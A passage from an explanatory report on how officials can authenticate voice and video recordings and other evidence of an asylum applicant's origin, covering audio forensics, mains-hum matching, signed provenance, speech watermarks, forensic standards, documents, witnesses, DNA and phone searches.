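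Video calls allow similar tests of the face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) compared real people with live face swaps in 108 sessions. A detector rated a fake face as more suspicious than a genuine one 87.8% of the time when the face was still, and 98.8% of the time when gestures were used. Turning the head worked best, while changes of expression gave no clear improvement. Covering part of the face made detection worse for one face-swapping program. The study also cites evidence that commercial systems can fail when an attacker feeds a prepared video stream into the call. Even a perfect test of the face wouldn't show that the voice was real, because software can change the sound without changing the picture.

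### Checking the file

If the recording already exists, an examiner has to work from the file and whatever is known about its history. SWGDE's guidance starts with questions for the person who submitted the recording: whether it is the original file, when, where and with what device it was made, who was present, who has held it since, and whether the laboratory could have the device.

Recorders and editing programs leave different traces in a file. In SWGDE's sample case, one party says that a recording of a conversation is continuous and the other says that someone paused it. Data at the start of the file identify the recorder as an Olympus WS-321M and give a start time of 11:26:07 and a stop time of 11:26:43, but the recording lasts only about four seconds because the device had paused for 32 seconds. The examiners made test recordings on another recorder of the same model, and a pause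 left the same kind of trace in the sound as in the disputed recording. When they cut part of the recording with Adobe's editing software, the program replaced the recorder's name in the file with its own.

Examiners can also look for signs that someone compressed the audio twice, for sudden jumps between neighbouring samples, and for a change in the small constant voltage that a recorder's circuits add to the signal. SWGDE says examiners should run every applicable test and not rely on just one. They may conclude that a recording is consistent with an original, that it is inconsistent with one, or that the tests are inconclusive, but they shouldn't claim to be certain that it is authentic.

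A finding that a file is "consistent with an original" does not rule out editing or a cloned voice. SWGDE warns that someone could edit a file and put it back on the device, though this may leave traces. It would be easier to play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and record it with the Olympus, which would produce a genuine recording of a fake voice.

Many messaging services compress a voice message again when someone sends it. SWGDE says examiners can no longer analyse the original file format after that, though some traces in the sound may remain. A refugee whose only old recordings are forwarded messages may be unable to authenticate them by their file format. If the original is still on a relative's phone, the relative might have to hand over the phone and everything else on it.

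### Matching the electrical hum

Recordings can also contain a faint hum from mains electricity, which alternates about 50 times a second in most countries and 60 in most of the Americas. The exact frequency drifts as supply and demand change, and it drifts in the same way across a whole grid at once. An examiner can extract the drift from a recording and compare it with a log of the grid's frequency. *The Electric Network Frequency (ENF) as an Aid to Authenticating Forensic Digital Audio Recordings* describes an automated version of this comparison that the Metropolitan Police's audio laboratory in London has used on evidence.

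The comparison is a correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(g − ḡ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²]

x is the frequency of the hum at each moment of the recording, g is the frequency of the grid at the same moment, and x̄ and ḡ are their averages. If the two frequencies rise and fall together, r is close to 1. To find when a recording was made, the examiner compares its hum with each stretch of the grid log and looks for the highest r. A sudden break in the hum may also show where someone cut the recording.

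Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, found a usable mains hum in only 38% of the audio recordings in their matching test, up from 10% before they improved the method. In those recordings, matching the hum to the grid separated true recording times from false ones perfectly, and could locate an unknown time to within about a second in a 24-hour grid log. Across all 40 recordings they report on, the method had a 77% chance of ranking a true case above a false one.

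A missing mains hum is weak evidence, because people record outdoors and good equipment can keep the hum out. The presence of a hum doesn't prove much either. Wyton and Rehman expected AI-generated video to lack the flicker that mains lighting causes, but the flicker was just as prominent as in real footage. A hum is strong evidence only if it matches the right grid at the right time, and even then it shows when someone made the recording, not whether the voice was live. A forger could play a clone aloud in a room with a mains hum, or add a hum recorded at the right time.

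Matching a recording's mains hum to grid records works poorly for anonymous calls. Traditional telephone lines carry little below about 300 hertz, so they remove the 50-hertz hum and its strongest multiples. The method also needs a log of the grid's frequency at the time of the recording. These logs are public for Britain and continental Europe, but China doesn't publish them. The hum can at best show where the recording was made, so a voice message that matches the British grid may come from someone who grew up in Aleppo, Cairo or Leeds.

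### Signed provenance metadata

Ordinary metadata, such as the recorder's name in the Olympus file, is easy to change. Provenance is a verifiable record of where, when and with what device a recording was made and how it was changed. Digital signatures can make this record much harder to forge. The recording device hashes the sound and details such as the time, then signs the hash with a secret key it stores. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is valid and that the file has not changed since. A program that edits the file can add its own signed entry. The best-known standard for this is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

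Checking a recording's digital signature is very reliable, but its value depends on what the device signed. A phone that signs everything its microphone picks up will also sign a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker. Someone who extracts the secret key can sign any file, and a phone whose clock is wrong can sign a recording with the wrong time.

Signatures are also easy to lose because messaging services often discard metadata, and most people's old voice messages never had a signature. If officials began to treat unsigned recordings as suspect, the burden would fall mainly on people with old or cheap phones. Signing can also put a refugee in danger if a recording whose signed metadata includes her device and location reaches the government she fled.

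### Watermarks in synthetic speech

A watermark marks the fakes instead of the genuine recordings. The company that makes a speech system adds a pattern to the sound that people can't hear but a matching program can find. *NeuMark* (2026) explains that the pattern can carry a message, such as a number identifying the system or the user. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that the pattern is in the sound itself, so it doesn't depend on metadata that a messaging service might remove.

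Existing watermarks often survive filtering, added noise and changes of volume, but they are more likely to be lost in neural codecs, compression programs that rebuild the sound during playback. The rebuilt sound keeps what listeners need but may lose a watermark they can't hear. According to *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026), ordinary storage and transmission now involve such codecs and noise removal, and watermarks added after synthesis don't survive them. A forger may therefore remove the watermark just by sending the message.

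Newer watermarking methods are more robust. Chernin and Fetaya trained theirs on distorted speech and added an error-correcting code, which can recover a message when part of it is missing. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that training with two codecs, Mimi and SNAC, gave promising resistance to codecs not used in training. Making a watermark stronger can also make it more audible, so developers have to balance the two.

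Watermarks, like provenance metadata, are missing from the output of tools whose makers don't add them. Someone who runs a free speech system on their own computer may also be able to remove the step that adds the watermark. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that speech is genuine. If half of all fakes come from tools that add a watermark, and 80% of those watermarks survive, then 40% of fakes have a detectable watermark and 60% do not. If genuine recordings almost never have one, its absence is only about 1.7 times as likely for a genuine recording as for a fake (1.00 / 0.60). Forgers who know about watermarks will avoid the tools that add them, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

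Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence. If the detector wrongly reported a watermark in 1 of every 10,000 genuine recordings, a positive result in this example would be 4,000 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine recording. It could still mislead, because someone might add a watermark to a genuine recording to discredit it. If the watermark's message includes a user number and the company cooperates, police may learn more about an anonymous caller from the watermark than from the accent. Users of these systems would give up some privacy, including people who use a synthetic voice because they have lost their own.

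### What the standards ask for

Standards for forensic work mostly regulate how experts reach and report conclusions. ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science in general, has five parts, on vocabulary, the collection and storage of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. The part on interpretation, which covers the likelihood ratio, matters most for an accent report. IAFPA's *Guidance* lists ISO 21043 among the resources for members who do casework, alongside ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories.

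The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) has published a manual on authenticating digital audio. According to Fraunhofer IDMT's *European forensic experts have published for the first time a practical guide*, the manual covers technical procedures, equipment, quality principles and recommended training. Like SWGDE's guidance, it concerns the recording and not the speaker's origin.

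The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2* (2025) came into force in England and Wales on 2 October 2025. It sets quality requirements for the investigation of crime, so it presumably doesn't apply to language reports in asylum cases. It has little effect on phoneticians even in criminal work, because speech and audio analysis was exempt from most of the code, subject to later review, as Pattison (2025) and other researchers at the University of York reported.

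The Forensic Science Regulator's *Speech and Audio Appendix*, now obsolete, required providers to get accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation is expensive for the many practitioners who work in small private laboratories, and the York researchers list validating methods as another obstacle. Minutes from the Digital Forensics Specialist Group (2026) show that a new working group is reviewing the old appendix while the regulator prepares version 3 of the code. The Forensic Science Regulator (2025) was drafting guidance on interpretation for all forensic activities, which should be useful for accent reports whether or not the exemption remains.

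The code also tells laboratories to look for relevant proficiency tests and comparisons between laboratories. Earnshaw (2026) and two colleagues are organising such comparisons for cleaning up and transcribing audio. Similar tests for accent profiling would help make up for the missing error rates, because a laboratory can follow and document every procedure and still be unable to tell the Kurmanji of Qamishli from that of Zakho.

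Asylum work has even less outside control. According to Cambier-Langeveld's account of the CELIA project, national case law and practical considerations determine how offices collect speech samples and report results, rather than scientific best practice. Agencies check their own quality and let outsiders see little of their work. CELIA plans to certify analysts and develop peer-reviewed training. Certification would be most useful if it included tests on speakers of known origin, which analysts have lacked so far.

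### Documents and knowledge of a place

Since authentication can't establish origin, officials need other evidence. A passport is usually the best evidence of nationality, and checking its paper, printing and chip takes little time. But it may not show where the holder grew up, and many refugees had to leave without one. A real passport can also contain false details. Islamic State captured blank passports in Syria, for example. Officials often can't ask the issuing government whether a document is genuine, because asking could reveal the applicant's claim and endanger relatives at home.

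School certificates, medical records and old photographs may show more about a person's upbringing, but they are usually easier to forge than a passport. Refugees from poor or rural families may also have few of them, so an official who expects such records will tend to believe people from richer families more readily.

Officials also test what applicants know about the place they claim to come from. If 90% of genuine applicants and 30% of false claimants can describe the road to the nearest market town, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a wrong one about 0.14. Among people who left as children, had little schooling or suffer from trauma, perhaps only 70% of genuine applicants would answer correctly. A wrong answer would then have a ratio of about 0.4, which is much weaker evidence against the applicant.

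The answers to ten such questions aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. Someone who has studied maps and videos of a town may get them all right, while someone from the town who rarely left her family's house may get most of them wrong. Questions about daily life are harder to prepare for than questions about landmarks, but an official needs reliable local knowledge to judge the answers. The official may also be wrong, because streets change names and people may use a name for their neighbourhood that isn't on any map.

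### Witnesses, relatives and phones

A witness who knew the applicant as a child can provide direct knowledge of where that person lived, which an accent can't. Charles Stopford's sister recognised him from a photograph, while experts could say only that he was probably North American. But a witness in an asylum case is often a friend or relative who wants the claim to succeed, and a witness still in the home country may be in danger if officials contact them. Interviewing two people separately about the same street or school can reveal an invented story, although honest people also remember things differently.

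DNA tests can show that two people are closely related. This helps if the applicant's brother has already proved that the family comes from Aleppo, but a match doesn't show that the applicant grew up there, because siblings can grow up in different countries. A test may also reveal that a man isn't the biological father of a child he has brought up.

DNA is much less suitable for inferring nationality directly. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a pilot project that used DNA, and the chemical composition of hair and nails, to check whether applicants came from Somalia. Scientists objected that ancestry doesn't follow national borders, and that hair and nails reflect only where someone has lived recently. The agency later abandoned the project. Dialect doesn't prove citizenship either, but genes are even less informative about upbringing, because a child inherits the same ones wherever the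 family lives.

A phone may contain years of messages, contacts, photographs and location records, which would be much harder to invent than a single recording in a cloned voice. It may also contain the applicant's old voice messages, along with other people's replies, and an analyst could compare these with how the applicant speaks now. But refugees buy second-hand phones, share them and lose them on the way. Messages in an Egyptian dialect may come from a previous owner or from friends the applicant met in Cairo.

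Searching a phone is also the most intrusive method, since it exposes the private lives of the applicant and everyone who has written to them. In March 2022 the High Court in London ruled against the Home Office's blanket policy of seizing phones from people who arrived in small boats. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that BAMF had acted unlawfully by reading an Afghan asylum applicant's phone without first considering less intrusive ways to check her identity. An office could reduce the intrusion by letting applicants choose what to show, but then they could leave out whatever contradicts their account.

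Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. If an applicant's accent has a likelihood ratio of 2, knowledge of the town a ratio of 3 and a neighbour's testimony a ratio of 5, their combined ratio is 30, which would raise the odds from 1:4 to 7.5:1, or a probability of about 88%. But a man from a village just across the border might have the same accent, know the town from market days and have a friend there willing to vouch for him. Multiplying the ratios would then overstate the evidence. An official would have to look for something that distinguishes the two places, such as a school register or a land record, or for a witness with no stake in the claim.
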